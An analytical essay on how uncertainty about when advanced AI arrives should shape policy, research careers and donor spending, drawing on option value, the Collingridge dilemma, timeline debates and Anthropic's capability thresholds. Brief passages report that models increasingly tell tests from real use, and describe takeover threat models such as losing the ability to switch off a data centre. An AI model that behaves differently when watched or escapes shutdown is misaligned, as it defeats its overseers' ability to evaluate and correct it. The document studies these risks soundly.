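Waiting also has a benefit, because people may learn something that changes their decision. Arrow and Fisher (1974), in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, considered whether to develop a piece of wilderness when the development can't be undone and nobody yet knows how much people will value the wilderness later. Leaving the land alone for now has extra value because people can still decide after they learn more. The economist Claude Henry published a similar result the same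 year and called it the irreversibility effect.

Suppose that developing the land is worth 60, and that preserving it will turn out to be worth either 20 or 90, with both equally likely. Preservation is worth 55 on average, so a planner who must make a permanent decision today should develop. A planner who can wait to learn the value of preservation will preserve the land if that value is 90 and develop it otherwise. That plan is worth 75 on average, so waiting is better if the delay itself reduces that value by less than 15.

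Quasi-option value is the OECD's name for the value of the information people gain by delaying an irreversible commitment. Companies face the same choice when they consider building a factory they couldn't resell. Fisher (1997), in *Investment Under Uncertainty and Option Value in Environmental Economics*, discusses how the wilderness result relates to later work on such investments by the economists Avinash Dixit and Robert Pindyck.

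The same reasoning is a serious argument for postponing an expensive precaution against AI. Suppose the precaution costs 30 and prevents a loss of 100, and there is a 50 percent chance that the danger is real. A government that acts now pays 30. One that can learn the truth by waiting a year pays 30 only if the danger is real, or 15 on average.

But the delay might make the precaution too late. Let q be the chance of that if the danger is real. Waiting then costs, on average,

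½ × [100q + 30(1 − q)] = 15 + 35q

This is less than 30 as long as q is below 43 percent, so the government can take quite a large risk of being late. If the loss is 10,000 instead of 100, q has to be below 0.3 percent. In the earlier example, a three-year delay added 3 percentage points to the risk of being late even at a hazard of 1 percent a year, which is ten times that limit.

Option value favours the choice that people can reverse. In Arrow and Fisher's example, that choice is preservation, because the planner can always develop the land later. With AI, it is usually restraint. A government can lift its restrictions on AI if it finds there was no danger, but if it allows superintelligent AI and then finds the danger was real, it may have no chance to correct its mistake.

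Restraint can also do permanent harm. The OECD notes that both the costs and the benefits of a policy may be irreversible. If a ten-year ban delays a cure, people die whom the cure would have saved, which is Bostrom's complaint about delay. A government might also refuse to give up emergency powers. These harms can outweigh a small enough risk of extinction, but unlike extinction, they leave people alive who can change the policy.

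An unsure government should therefore begin with steps that it can reverse cheaply and learn from. It can hire people who know how to test AI systems and let them go if the danger turns out to be small. Waiting without investigating has no option value, because the government learns nothing while it waits.

### Why the evidence may come too late

In the wilderness example, acting later is as easy as acting now, but David Collingridge thought that with technology, acting later was often harder. He argued in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980) that people can easily change a new technology, but don't yet know what harm it will do. By the time they know, so much depends on it that changing it is slow and expensive. This is called the Collingridge dilemma. One of his examples was the car. Early in the twentieth century, a British royal commission thought the worst problem with cars was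 the dust they raised from untarred roads. When the larger problems became obvious, people had already built towns and businesses around driving.

The dilemma implies that waiting can lengthen the lead time. Suppose a restriction on AI would take five years to put in place if the government started now, but each year of delay adds six months because more companies come to depend on AI. If the government waits three years, the restriction takes six and a half years and is ready nine and a half years from now. At a hazard of 10 percent a year, the chance that it is ready before the catastrophe is 39 percent, compared with 45 percent if the lead time had stayed at five years.

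The lead time could also shrink. AI might speed up safety research, or a frightening accident might lead politicians to pass a law in weeks that would normally take years. If each year of waiting shortens the lead time by a full year, preparation finishes no later than if it had started right away. People who want to postpone safety work until better AI can help with it are counting on something like this. They also need the better AI to be safe enough to use and to arrive before the point of no return.

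Collingridge did not expect better forecasting to solve the problem. He recommended choosing technologies and policies that people can easily correct if they turn out to be mistakes. Considering option value leads to similar advice.

A related problem arises when a technology changes faster than researchers can study it. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) calls this the "evidence dilemma". If governments act before they have good evidence, they may adopt ineffective or harmful measures that can be hard to remove, but waiting for conclusive evidence may leave people unprotected. More than 100 experts contributed to the report, which doesn't recommend any particular policy.

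Rules for large AI models show how acting early can go wrong. Some apply only to models whose training used more than a set amount of computing power. Developers have since found that they can also improve results by using more computing power each time a model answers. A model can therefore become more capable without crossing the threshold.

Waiting also has problems, as Bengio and colleagues explain. The best AI systems improve noticeably from month to month, while major laws usually take years. Tests before release don't reliably predict how a system will behave in use, and models now distinguish tests from real use more often than they did. Developers also keep much of what they know private.

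The dilemma is worse for some risks than for others. Criminals already use AI for fraud and cyberattacks, so investigators can study real cases and governments can adjust their rules. Bengio and colleagues judged that the systems they reviewed lacked the capabilities to cause a loss of control, so evidence about that risk had to come from laboratory experiments, models and theory. If conclusive evidence means an actual case, it may come only when it is too late to regain control.

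Governments that aren't ready to pass a strict law can still adopt measures that produce evidence. China, the European Union and the United States have begun to introduce some, such as safety evaluations, incident reports and protection for whistleblowers. Bengio and colleagues say these measures are too recent for anyone to know how useful they will be. But the measures cost much less than a ban and make a later decision better informed.

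In 2025, several AI companies also acted without conclusive evidence. They released new models with extra safeguards because their tests could not rule out that the models would help a novice make biological weapons. Acting whenever a danger cannot be ruled out is a sensible standard if the safeguard imposes little burden and the harm would be enormous. It would be a poor standard for very burdensome measures, because nobody can rule out every danger.

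### Which work to do early

People who start now still have to choose what to work on. Ord argues in *The timing of labour aimed at reducing existential risk* (2014) that an hour of work can be worth ten times as much, or a tenth as much, depending on when someone does it.

Ord's reason for waiting is what he calls nearsightedness. The further away a danger is, the harder it is to see what form it will take and what would help. A researcher who spends ten years on AI safety may later find that they studied the wrong kind of AI, that regulation mattered more, or that ordinary AI researchers would have solved the problem anyway. In 2014 nobody could have known that large language models would lead the field, so anyone who designed safeguards for one kind of AI then might easily have picked the wrong one.

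Ord gives four reasons to do some work early:

- Changing direction is worth more the sooner it happens. If a movement is training the wrong specialists, it should find out before it has trained hundreds of them.
- Education, better management and political influence keep paying off, so people who acquire them early have longer to use them.
- Money and movements can grow. Ord thinks one hour spent recruiting people early might produce a hundred hours of work later.
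- Some work has to happen in sequence, as a builder has to finish one storey before starting the next. Hiring more people at the last minute won't make up for the missing years. Ord is least sure of this reason, because the examples he found in business cover only a couple of years.

He concluded that people should spend the next decade mainly on finding the right direction, building skills and recruiting, and leave most research on specific dangers until later. He allowed for exceptions because some early research helps show whether a danger is real, or makes the subject respectable enough to attract other academics. A movement that never produces anything concrete will also struggle to keep its supporters.

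This advice depended on when roughly human-level AI would arrive. Ord relied on a survey of 174 experts whose median estimate was 2040, or 2050 among the most prominent researchers. That left about 25 to 35 years, enough time for growth to matter. If a movement grows by 20 percent a year, an early addition to it becomes about 95 times as large in 25 years but only about 2.5 times as large in five.

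Given the forecasts of late 2026, Ord's reasoning favours direct work much more strongly. Researchers can now experiment on systems that may closely resemble the dangerous ones, so nearsightedness is a weaker reason to wait, and recruits have less time to recruit others. His plan was also fairly robust to the error in the date. A person who followed it would have moved towards direct research in about 2024, ten years before an arrival in 2034 but only three before one in 2027. The plan doesn't settle how to divide effort when both dates are possible.

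Ord's tenfold figures are judgements, and he called for quantitative models to test them. The direction of each effect is more reliable than its size. Money, trained people and political influence are useful against many dangers, so they keep more of their value than specialised research does if a forecast turns out to be wrong.

### Different starting times for different policies

Governments have to make the same distinction between policies. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a report for the research organisation RAND, reviews methods for forecasting AGI and advises governments not to base all their plans on one date. Language models did most of the drafting, and the human researchers directed, checked and revised it. Military planners prepare for a crisis over Taiwan without first agreeing on how likely it is, and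 Sarma and colleagues think governments should treat AI similarly.

Sarma and colleagues describe the consequences of preparing too late and too early. If transformative AI arrives in the early 2030s and governments aren't ready, companies may release dangerous systems without safeguards. If it arrives in 2050, governments that prepared in the 2020s will have paid early for experts and testing facilities that are useful anyway. But badly designed early rules could protect large companies from smaller competitors, hold back defensive uses of AI and discourage research. These harms are easy to overlook because nobody can count the inventions never attempted. They also warn that people could use the threat of catastrophe to justify almost any amount of spending.

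They recommend a different timing for each kind of policy.

| Policy | When to act | What can't wait |
|---|---|---|
| Security and safety | When AI shows a dangerous capability, even before its release | Access to unreleased models and people able to test them |
| Research and innovation | Continuously, whatever the forecast | Training, research programmes and computing facilities |
| Help for workers | When jobs, wages or productivity visibly change | Money for unemployment insurance, retraining schemes and benefits that workers keep when they change jobs |

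The last column matters most, because a government can respond quickly to a sign of trouble only if it has already done the slow work. It can raise unemployment payments within weeks if it has a working payment system and the money, but Sarma and colleagues estimate that putting these in place takes years of legislation and administration. They add that if AI suddenly replaced many kinds of office work, retraining might fail altogether because there might be few new jobs to train for.

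The advice on innovation is harder to accept for someone who thinks advanced AI could kill everyone. Continuous support for AI research may make dangerous systems arrive sooner, which leaves less time for other precautions. Sarma and colleagues themselves observe that optimistic forecasts attract money and talent and so may speed development. Their advice makes more sense for safety research and defences against cyberattacks than for work that makes the most powerful models more capable.

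They also call AGI in 2027 versus AGI in 2030 "a distinction of limited operational consequence". That is true of a fifteen-year programme, which would miss both dates, and of a one-month programme, which could meet both. But a two-year precaution started in January 2027 would be in time for AGI in 2030 but not for AGI in 2027. Sarma and colleagues acknowledge that many of their recommended preparations would not be ready under the shortest credible forecasts. In that case, they advise governments to begin immediately and prioritise whatever they can finish quickly.

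## Should people plan for early arrival, late arrival or both?

A government can start quick and slow precautions at the same time, but a researcher has one career and a charity has one budget, so they have to choose which arrival dates to prepare for. Some people who worry about AI think the date should hardly affect what researchers and charities do. Others would prepare mainly for an early arrival even if a later one is more likely, and others would spread the effort over a wide range of dates.

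### The case that the date changes little

Holly Elmore leads PauseAI US, which campaigns to halt development of the most powerful AI until it is safe to continue. In April 2025 Elmore argued that people had known for at least two years that the risk was too high and too close, so they should act to reduce it. In Elmore's view, a pause is worth demanding whether AI progresses faster or slower than expected, and a plan that changes with every new forecast was probably too fragile to begin with.

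Elmore had also seen forecasts lead people into bad decisions. Some gave up projects that might not reach their full effect until 2029 and spent months looking for faster ones, which were usually worse. They assumed that a project had to be finished by the median date to do any good. But a five-year campaign that does a fifth of its good each year will have done three fifths of it if AI arrives after three years. AI also has an even chance of arriving later than the median date.

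In November 2025 a blogger argued that it makes no difference whether superintelligence comes in 5 years or 20, if it comes within the reader's lifetime. People who doubted predictions of any particular year often accepted this, and it convinced them that the problem mattered. The argument is a good reason to care about AI risk, but it is less useful for deciding what to do. One reader pointed out that if superintelligence is far enough away, people could first use gene editing to produce more intelligent researchers, a plan that is hopeless if it is five years away. The blogger conceded that the date matters for most technical work.

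The most careful argument that AI timelines matter little for planning concerns alignment research, which tries to make AI systems pursue the goals people intend. In *AGI Timelines Are Mostly Not Strategically Relevant To Alignment*, John Wentworth (2022) estimated that researchers could build, test and deploy their best current idea within about 18 months. If AGI is further off than that, he argued, they should look for better ideas, whether it is 10 years away or 100. The threshold is longer for recruitment, where an organisation might have to choose between an experienced researcher and a brilliant beginner who needs three to five years of study. If AGI is more than about five years away, the organisation should invest in training.

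Other researchers objected that a later AGI is less likely to resemble today's models, so methods for seeing what happens inside a current model might fail completely on it. Wentworth agreed that the design matters, but thought people should try to predict the design instead of the date. The two are hard to separate, though. If the world lost the ability to make computer chips, AGI would come later, and researchers would have time to invent designs that need less computing power.

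Zach Stein-Perlman replied that people who work on policy use forecasts to set their priorities, and worried that readers would remember only that "timelines don't matter". Asked for an example, others suggested buying up the world's AI chips. Wentworth answered that manufacturers would raise prices within months and make more chips within about two years, and new manufacturers would enter within about five. This decision therefore depends on the date, because the purchase is worth considering only if AGI is less than about five years away. Laws can also take about five years to put in place.

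Under Wentworth's rule, dates matter when there is a real chance of AGI within 18 months. The forecasts of late 2026 now meet that condition, since Lifland and colleagues put the chance of AI that outperforms top experts before 2028 at 35 to 65 percent. A researcher who gives that forecast even modest weight should now ask which existing safety methods could be in use by the end of 2027.

### The case for working mainly on early arrival

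Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, thinks most people in the field should concentrate on early arrival. In the spring of 2026, Greenblatt gave about a 25 percent chance that AI would fully automate AI research within two and a half years, and 50 percent within five. The argument depends as much on leverage as on these probabilities. Leverage is how much a unit of effort changes the outcome if AI arrives at a particular time.

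Greenblatt thinks early arrival offers more leverage for several reasons. Few people are working on the problem now, whereas if AI takes 15 years, governments and many more researchers will probably have joined in. The work is also easier to target, because people know which companies are likely to build the AI, roughly how they will build it and which politicians will be in office. People tend to think more clearly about a concrete, immediate problem than a remote one. Finally, Greenblatt expects early arrival to be more dangerous, and thinks most kinds of work achieve more where the danger is greater.

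This last reason holds only up to a point. A common assumption is that the chance of a good outcome rises along an S-shaped curve as people prepare. If that chance is Q, and the curve is the standard logistic one, a little more preparation raises it by an amount proportional to

Q × (1 − Q)

The chance of success multiplied by the chance of failure is 0.25 when the chance of success is 50 percent, 0.09 when it is 90 percent and about 0.01 when it is 1 percent. Effort therefore achieves most when success and failure are equally likely. Someone who expects a 50 percent risk from early AI and a 10 percent risk from late AI should think effort achieves 2.8 times as much if AI comes early. Someone who expects a 99 percent risk from early AI and an 80 percent risk from late AI should think it achieves about 16 times as much if AI comes late. So extreme pessimists may have the best reason to plan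 for a late arrival. In *What timelines to act on*, Delaney calls this reasoning "playing to your outs", after a losing card player who plays as if the one card that could help will turn up.

Will MacAskill and Mia Taylor question the argument on other grounds in Forethought's *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* (2026), pointing out that the value of preventing an AI takeover depends on how good the future would be without one. They think an early, sudden arrival makes it more likely that a handful of people seize power, while a late one makes it more likely that China's government leads. Each estimated the chance that a future without an AI takeover would be close to the best possible.

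| AI research fully automated by the end of | Taylor | MacAskill |
|---|---|---|
| 2027 | 21% | 4.4% |
| 2035 | 27% | 6.8% |
| 2045 | 14% | 4.3% |

On these figures, preventing a takeover in 2035 is worth about 1.3 to 1.5 times as much as preventing one in 2027. Leaving aside which date is likelier, someone who could cut the risk by 1 percentage point in 2035 should therefore focus on 2027 only if they could cut it by more than 1.3 to 1.5 points then. MacAskill and Taylor think experienced researchers and policymakers who can start today probably meet that threshold, but donors probably don't, because it is hard to spend tens of billions of dollars well in a year or two. For people who want to improve the future in other ways, such as preventing coups, they favour focusing on dates more than ten years away.

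One of the two estimates for 2027 is almost five times the other, and MacAskill and Taylor admit that they might have ranked the dates differently on another day. Their general point is more reliable than their numbers. Greenblatt is more sympathetic to it than to any other objection, but he doubts that most of the effort should go to improving the future in these other ways, or that such work has more leverage if AI comes late.

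### The case for a broad range

Toby Ord thinks whether AI timelines are short or long is the wrong question to start from. In Forethought's *Broad Timelines*, published in March 2026, he gives a median of 2038 for transformative AI and an 80 percent chance that it takes between 3 and 100 years to arrive. He defines transformative AI as AI that could take over the world if its goals conflicted with ours, and that doubles the rate of scientific and technological progress.

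His main reason for such a wide range is that well-informed people disagree, and nobody can reasonably be sure that all the others are wrong. Many of them are also very uncertain. Ord divides one of Kokotajlo's forecasts by American presidential term, with 28 percent for the current term, 35 percent for the next, 13 percent for the one after and 24 percent for all later ones. Someone who planned only for the most likely term would be wrong about two times in three.

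Uncertainty about when AI will arrive doesn't justify picking the date one likes best. Ord compares this to a mayor who hears that the local volcano has a 20 percent chance of erupting next year and carries on as if it won't, because the experts also find it credible that it won't. People also can't wait until the uncertainty is resolved, since that probably won't happen until AI is already changing the world.

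Ord accepts part of the case for planning for early arrival. He thinks governments, academics and civil society should put more effort into preparing for it than its probability alone would justify, because that is when people will be least prepared. But he warns that those who already work on AI risk may have gone beyond insuring against an early date and started betting on one, though he admits that it is hard to know how the whole field divides its work.

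If AI arrives in 2035, the world will be different by then. There could be another president, other leading companies, a large Chinese chip industry and double-digit unemployment. Knowledge of today's models and friendships with today's officials may be of little use. Ord concludes that people should be slower to compromise their values to please those now in power, and more careful about making claims that would discredit them if AI comes late.

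A late arrival also leaves time for work that takes years to produce results, such as founding a research field or training students. In 2009 Ord and MacAskill founded Giving What We Can, whose members pledge part of their income to charity. Seventeen years later it had more than 10,000 members, and Ord credits it with thousands of times the good he could have done alone. Ord chose a successful example from years in which transformative AI didn't arrive, so it shows how much good slow work can do but not how often it succeeds.

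### A five-year book under shorter forecasts

Ord once thought it was too late to write another book about the risks from AI. A book takes about five years to have an effect, including planning, writing, publication and a year or more for people to read it and act. But he sees only about a one-in-five chance of transformative AI within five years. Even if the book would be worthless once transformative AI arrived, its expected value is still about 80 percent of its value with no deadline.

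The November 2026 forecasts change this result a great deal. Suppose an author starts in January 2027, so that the book has its effect at the end of 2031. The table uses the lowest and highest probabilities that Lifland and colleagues give for AI outdoing top experts before 2028. It assumes that if such AI hasn't arrived by then, it has a 10 percent chance of arriving in each of the next four years. The last column shows how much better the book must be than a project that has its effect immediately.

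| Forecast | Value the book keeps | How many times better it must be |
|---|---|---|
| Ord, March 2026 | 80% | 1.25 |
| November 2026, 35 percent before 2028 | 43% | 2.3 |
| November 2026, 65 percent before 2028 | 23% | 4.4 |

Under Ord's method, the new forecast is one informed opinion among several. An author who gave it the same weight as his March forecast would expect the book to keep between 51 and 61 percent of its value. That range may still be too high, because Ord wrote before METR's evidence that AI research was speeding up.

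Ord's claim that a five-year project loses little no longer holds. He also guessed that about half of the people whose best option takes five to ten years to produce results should stick with it after considering the date. That share now looks too high, though some people should still do so, because a person's best option is often several times better than the next one. His advice against planning for a single year still holds in full. Even at the top of the November range, there is about a one-in-three chance that such AI will not exist when 2028 begins, and someone who had dropped every slow project would then have nothing under way.

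### Should someone take a master's degree?

Trevor Levin's *Timelines to what?* (2026) uses a career choice to show how a decision can depend on the way a person uses a forecast. In the example, someone who wants to work on AI policy can take a job in January 2027 or spend two years on a master's degree first. The degree would make them 40 percent more effective each year from 2029 to 2036, but would make no difference after that, because employers will by then care about the rest of their career instead.

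The simplest method uses only the median date. If that is the end of 2033, a person who skips the degree works for seven years before transformative AI arrives. A person who takes the degree works for five years, each worth 1.4 years of work without it, so the two choices are equal.

The next method uses the whole distribution. Take the forecast imagined earlier, which also has its median at the end of 2033, with a 10 percent chance before 2028, 25 percent before 2030 and 75 percent before 2045. If each year is weighted by the probability that AI hasn't arrived yet, the person can expect 1.8 useful years in 2027 and 2028 and 4.7 from 2029 to 2036. Skipping the degree is then worth 6.5, and taking it is worth 1.4 × 4.7, or about 6.6. The degree is now slightly better because this method counts the chance of useful work after 2033, which the median method ignored.

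Both methods treat work as worthless once AI arrives. Levin thinks that is a mistake, because people will make some of the most important decisions about AI, including how to use it, after it passes a milestone. It is better to ask when the important decisions will come. Greenblatt roughly estimated that 15 percent of their total importance falls before 2029, 25 percent from 2029 to 2032, 20 percent from 2033 to 2036 and 40 percent later. Without the degree, the person contributes to the first 60 percent at the ordinary rate, for a score of 60. With it, they miss the first 15 percent and contribute to the next 45 percent at 1.4 times that rate, for a score of 63, so the degree wins more clearly than before.

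Accounting for leverage, or how much a given amount of effort achieves, reverses the result. Levin supposes that effort achieves three times as much before 2029 as it does from 2029 to 2036, and a third as much after 2036 as in that middle period.

| Period | Importance of decisions | Leverage | Product | Share of total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before 2029 | 15 | 3 | 45 | 44% |
| 2029 to 2032 | 25 | 1 | 25 | 24% |
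| 2033 to 2036 | 20 | 1 | 20 | 19% |
| After 2036 | 40 | ⅓ | 13.3 | 13% |

Skipping the degree now scores 87 (44 + 24 + 19), and taking it scores 61 (1.4 times the sum of the two middle shares). The degree would have to double the person's effectiveness, rather than raise it by 40 percent, to break even.

Levin's weights are guesses adapted from a 2024 staff survey that asked a slightly different question, and Levin writes that they may be "totally wrong". But the conclusion doesn't depend on a threefold advantage. With Greenblatt's percentages, the degree is the worse choice whenever effort before 2029 has more than 1.2 times the leverage of effort in the following eight years.

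If the important decisions came slightly earlier, so that the share before 2029 rose from 15 to 18 percent and the others shrank in proportion, the degree would lose even without weighting for leverage. Anyone who accepts the November forecasts should probably put that share above 18 percent. But the example is so finely balanced that a different degree could easily change the answer. A one-year degree, or one that could be done part-time alongside a policy job, would give up much less of the early period.

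### How fast should a donor spend?

Donors have a similar choice, because money they don't spend now can grow and pay for more work later. Cook and Corlouer (2022), in *The optimal timing of spending on AGI safety work*, built a model of a single donor who controls all the money set aside for AI safety. Each year the donor can invest it, spend it on safety research or spend it on influence over the people who develop AI. The best plan maximises

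∫ p(t) × Q(t) × e^(−dt) dt

Here p(t) is the probability that AGI arrives at time t, and Q(t) is the chance that it goes well if it arrives then. Q(t) rises along an S-shaped curve as research and influence increase. The last factor discounts later success at a rate d of 2 percent a year, mainly to allow for other catastrophes.

Spending has steeply diminishing returns, so doubling the research budget for a year produces only about 1.23 times as much new research. Influence also fades by half in just under three years, because companies lose their lead and new ones appear. The table gives the best average share of the fund to spend each year between 2022 and 2030.

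| Difficulty of making AGI go well | Median arrival 2030 | 2040 | 2050 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 25% | 18% | 15% |
| Medium | 30% | 12% | 10% |
| Hard | 35% | 8% | about 5% |

A harder problem calls for faster spending if AGI is coming soon, but slower spending if it is coming late. In the late case, a small fund achieves little on the flat part of the curve, so the donor does better to let it grow first. Donors were then spending at most 3 percent a year, less than the model's best rate in every case.

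These percentages are fragile. The model has about 40 adjustable inputs, and Cook gave some of them only five minutes' thought. It leaves out most research that other people would do anyway, and it assumes that spending can't delay AGI. Cook and Corlouer based the size of the fund on the wealth of effective altruist donors. More than half of that wealth belonged to Sam Bankman-Fried, whose company FTX went bankrupt less than three weeks after they published. In their model, a donor with much less money should save more of it at first.

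A researcher who checked the model found errors that he thought made its numerical results unreliable. In one part, the value of last-minute spending depended on whether the user entered money in dollars or in millions of dollars. Cook replied that the main results didn't use that part, but hadn't yet worked through the other errors. A rival model, in *How do AI timelines affect the urgency of working on AI safety?*, gives a best spending rate of no more than 5 percent a year even if AGI comes early, though its author says that this model is wrong too. Both models suggest that donors should spend faster if AGI is near, but their rates differ by a factor of up to seven.

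Cook later used the first model to calculate the value of better forecasts. If a donor is nearly certain of the wrong date, then learns the right one and changes plan, the chance of success rises by roughly 20 to 35 percent of its previous level. Changing one's confidence in early arrival by less than 10 percentage points makes almost no difference. Elmore is therefore right, at least in this model, that most small updates don't justify a new plan, though an update as large as November's might.

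### Which work suits which date

People can plan for different dates even if they agree on the probabilities. Delaney sorts several kinds of work by when they would produce benefits, and MacAskill and Taylor add others.

| Work | When it is most useful | Suggested by |
|---|---|---|
| Policy and governance inside AI companies | Very early arrival | Delaney |
| Detailed safety plans that use existing techniques | Early | MacAskill and Taylor |
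| American government policy | Almost any date | Delaney |
| Chinese policy, and policy in middle powers | Medium or late | Delaney |
| Building a career or recruiting newcomers | Medium or late | Delaney |
| Reaching school and university students | 2035 or later | MacAskill and Taylor |
| Backing candidates for junior political office | 2035 or later | MacAskill and Taylor |

A person's position matters as much as their forecast in deciding which arrival date to plan for. Delaney thinks staff at the leading AI companies and in key government jobs should plan for very early arrival, and school pupils for a later one. Many people in the field are also young, and will have more influence in ten years than now.

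For the field as a whole, Delaney finds the arguments for planning for early arrival slightly stronger and suggests focusing on about the 30th percentile of one's forecast. For the forecast in the degree example, that is late 2030 instead of the end of 2033. One reason is that a person who thinks AI will probably go well may expect most of the danger to come from unusually early arrival. Suppose there is a 30 percent chance of early arrival with a 40 percent risk of catastrophe, and a 70 percent chance of late arrival with a 5 percent risk. Early arrival then accounts for 77 percent of the danger.

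Another reason is that switching from early plans to late ones is easier than the reverse. Someone who prepared for AI to arrive in 2030 still has time to make a new plan if it doesn't, but someone who planned for 2045 has no such time if AI arrives in 2030. Work that has to happen in sequence, such as recruitment and perhaps an international agreement, is an exception. Delaney calls the 30th-percentile rule very simplistic and says that, in principle, people should weight their effect at each possible arrival date by the probability of that date.

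### Probability, leverage and transfer

The three camps disagree partly about probability. If Ord is right about a one-in-five chance of transformative AI within five years, effort must have four times as much leverage in those years for early arrival to deserve as much attention as all later dates combined. With a 50 percent chance, like Greenblatt's for automated AI research, any advantage in leverage means early arrival deserves more attention.

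They also disagree about how well work transfers, meaning how much of its value it keeps if AI arrives at a different time from the one it was meant for. Let p be the chance of early arrival and L the leverage of early work compared with late work. Suppose that work aimed at early arrival keeps a fraction a of its value if AI comes late, and that work aimed at late arrival keeps a fraction b if AI comes early. Aiming early is then better when

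p × L × (1 − b) > (1 − p) × (1 − a)

Elmore in effect claims that a and b are both close to 1 for a good enough plan. Both sides of the inequality are then close to zero, so the date hardly matters. That may be true of the demand for a pause, but a campaign that needs six years to win a pause won't help if AI arrives in two.

Greenblatt thinks a is high and b is lower. Ord's book is an extreme case of a low b, which is zero because the book does nothing if AI comes first. With Ord's 20 percent for p and no difference in leverage, an equally valuable early project is still a better choice than the book if it would keep more than 75 percent of its value in a late arrival. If early work has three times the leverage, that threshold falls to 25 percent.

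There is very little evidence about these fractions. Cook guessed in 2022 that between 1 and 30 percent of research on the language models of the time would still be useful if AGI didn't come until 2050, a range that includes the 25 percent threshold. Research on today's models would probably keep more of its value until 2035 than until 2050, and an experienced team or a law that covers any kind of AI might keep most of its value. Researchers could narrow the range by checking how much of the safety work done ten years ago they still use, which would be easier than settling when AI will arrive.

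## Can decisions be tied to warning signs instead of dates?

A company or government can decide in advance what it will do if AI shows a particular ability, without predicting when that will happen. People who work on AI policy call such a plan an if-then commitment. Similarly, a village below a dam doesn't need to predict the next flood if everyone agrees to leave when the water reaches a painted line. In AI, a capability threshold serves the same purpose as the painted line. It is the level of ability at which a developer must have certain safeguards in place or stop.

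Someone who expects dangerous AI in 2027 and someone who expects it in 2050 can sign the same commitment to act once AI shows a specified ability. If the ability never appears, neither of them has given up much.

### Anthropic's thresholds

Anthropic published the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023. The policy defined capability levels and the safeguards each one required, as the research organisation GovAI explains in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*. Anthropic promised to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before its AI reached the next level.

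One threshold concerns AI that does AI research. Such AI might not hurt anyone itself, but it could make every other dangerous ability arrive sooner, so it serves as an early warning. In March 2025, according to Anthropic's version history, the company split this threshold in two. One part covered AI that could do all the work of an entry-level researcher, and the other covered AI that dramatically accelerated progress. Under Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), in effect since July, dramatic acceleration has two conditions, which Cotra summarises:

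- Anthropic observes or expects capabilities to improve at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to research.
- The plausible cause is that AI is automating research, and not that computing power or other inputs are growing faster.

Neither condition mentions a year. The word "expects" also allows Anthropic to declare the threshold met before any existing model has met it.

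Anthropic has weakened its promises about what it will do at a threshold. In February 2026, it replaced the original design of its Responsible Scaling Policy with version 3.0, which Anthropic (2026) describes as a voluntary framework. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) urged the company to reverse its "walk-back on pause commitments" and to define its thresholds with numbers. According to *Anthropic Releases Responsible Scaling Policy v3.0 with New Safety Roadmap*, Anthropic had admitted that the thresholds were "far more ambiguous" than it expected.

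Other companies have similar difficulties. *Evaluating AI Providers’ Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) counts twelve companies that published a safety framework after a 2024 summit in Seoul. The Future of Life Institute found that even the fuller recent versions sometimes lack numerical thresholds, independent audits or a clear statement of who decides.

### A law that relies on the companies' thresholds

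GovAI names California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, among the laws that build on these frameworks. It requires large developers to publish a framework, protect whistleblowers and report serious safety incidents within 15 days, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026).

SB 53 makes if-then commitments easier to check, but it doesn't require them to be strict. Each company defines its own thresholds for dangerous abilities and its own safeguards, and must then follow what it has published. It can later change them if it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days. Ignoring its own threshold would break the law, but a company can avoid this by raising the threshold in time.

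### Safeguards that are ready at any time

In *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), Shah, Irpan and colleagues at Google DeepMind write that they are highly uncertain when powerful AI will arrive but find it plausible by 2030. They therefore want an "anytime" approach, in which a company can quickly put safeguards into use whenever it needs them.

This affects which research Shah and colleagues prefer. A method with a general theoretical guarantee might be safer than today's rough, experimental ones, but nobody knows whether it would be ready in time. They concentrate on methods that fit into the way companies already train and run models, such as teaching a model to refuse harmful requests, monitoring what it does and restricting who can use it. In effect, they accept weaker safeguards that can be ready sooner.

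The approach also depends on Shah and colleagues' assumption that AI capabilities will not jump suddenly while computing power and research effort grow gradually. Developers could then test their safeguards on each generation of AI and prepare for the next few. Shah and colleagues think progress could still be fast, because AI could automate research and leave people very little time to react. In that case, AI would have to do more of the safety work itself. They also leave the new risks of superintelligence to future research, so their safeguards may not work against the danger that most worries Yudkowsky and Soares.

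### Will people agree that the alarm has gone off?

In his 2017 essay *There's No Fire Alarm for Artificial General Intelligence*, Yudkowsky argued that people would not agree on any sign of AGI until it was too late. He began with a 1968 experiment in which smoke seeped into a room while students filled in a questionnaire. Three quarters of the students who were alone reported the smoke, but only one in ten did when they sat with two actors who ignored it.

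A fire alarm helps because everyone hears it and knows that everyone else has heard it, so nobody feels foolish for leaving. Yudkowsky expected no such alarm for AGI, because after each advance some respected experts would still say it was decades away.

The problem is worse if the clearest signs come last. AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* considers how an assessor could tell that an AI takeover had become irreversible. A billion deaths would be unmistakable, but the point of no return might have passed long before. A much earlier sign would be a chief executive losing the ability to switch off their company's data centre, but this is still somewhat vague, and people might not agree to use it.

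Anthropic's threshold for dramatic acceleration has now tested Yudkowsky's argument. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) and *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) quote what the company said as it approached the threshold.

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| August | Anthropic says publicly that AI has made its research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2" |
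| Early November | Its share prospectus says it "may imminently meet" the threshold |
| 5 November | METR publishes its estimate that Anthropic's progress has roughly doubled |
| 9 November | Anthropic says its new model, Claude Mythos 5.2, has not met the threshold, "though this assessment is uncertain" |
| 10 November | Anthropic tells investors it has met the threshold, because of its overall rate of progress and what it expects from future models |

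As Zinner points out, the last two statements are compatible because one is about a single model and the other is about where the research is heading. But the August statement left out some doubt. According to Brinsa, the private version of that report added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall", and METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from one of the company's indicators. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from the models of 15 July was low, but thought those models might already have crossed the early warning threshold.

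If they had, Anthropic took almost four months to say so. At twice the old pace, AI improves as much in four months as it used to in eight.

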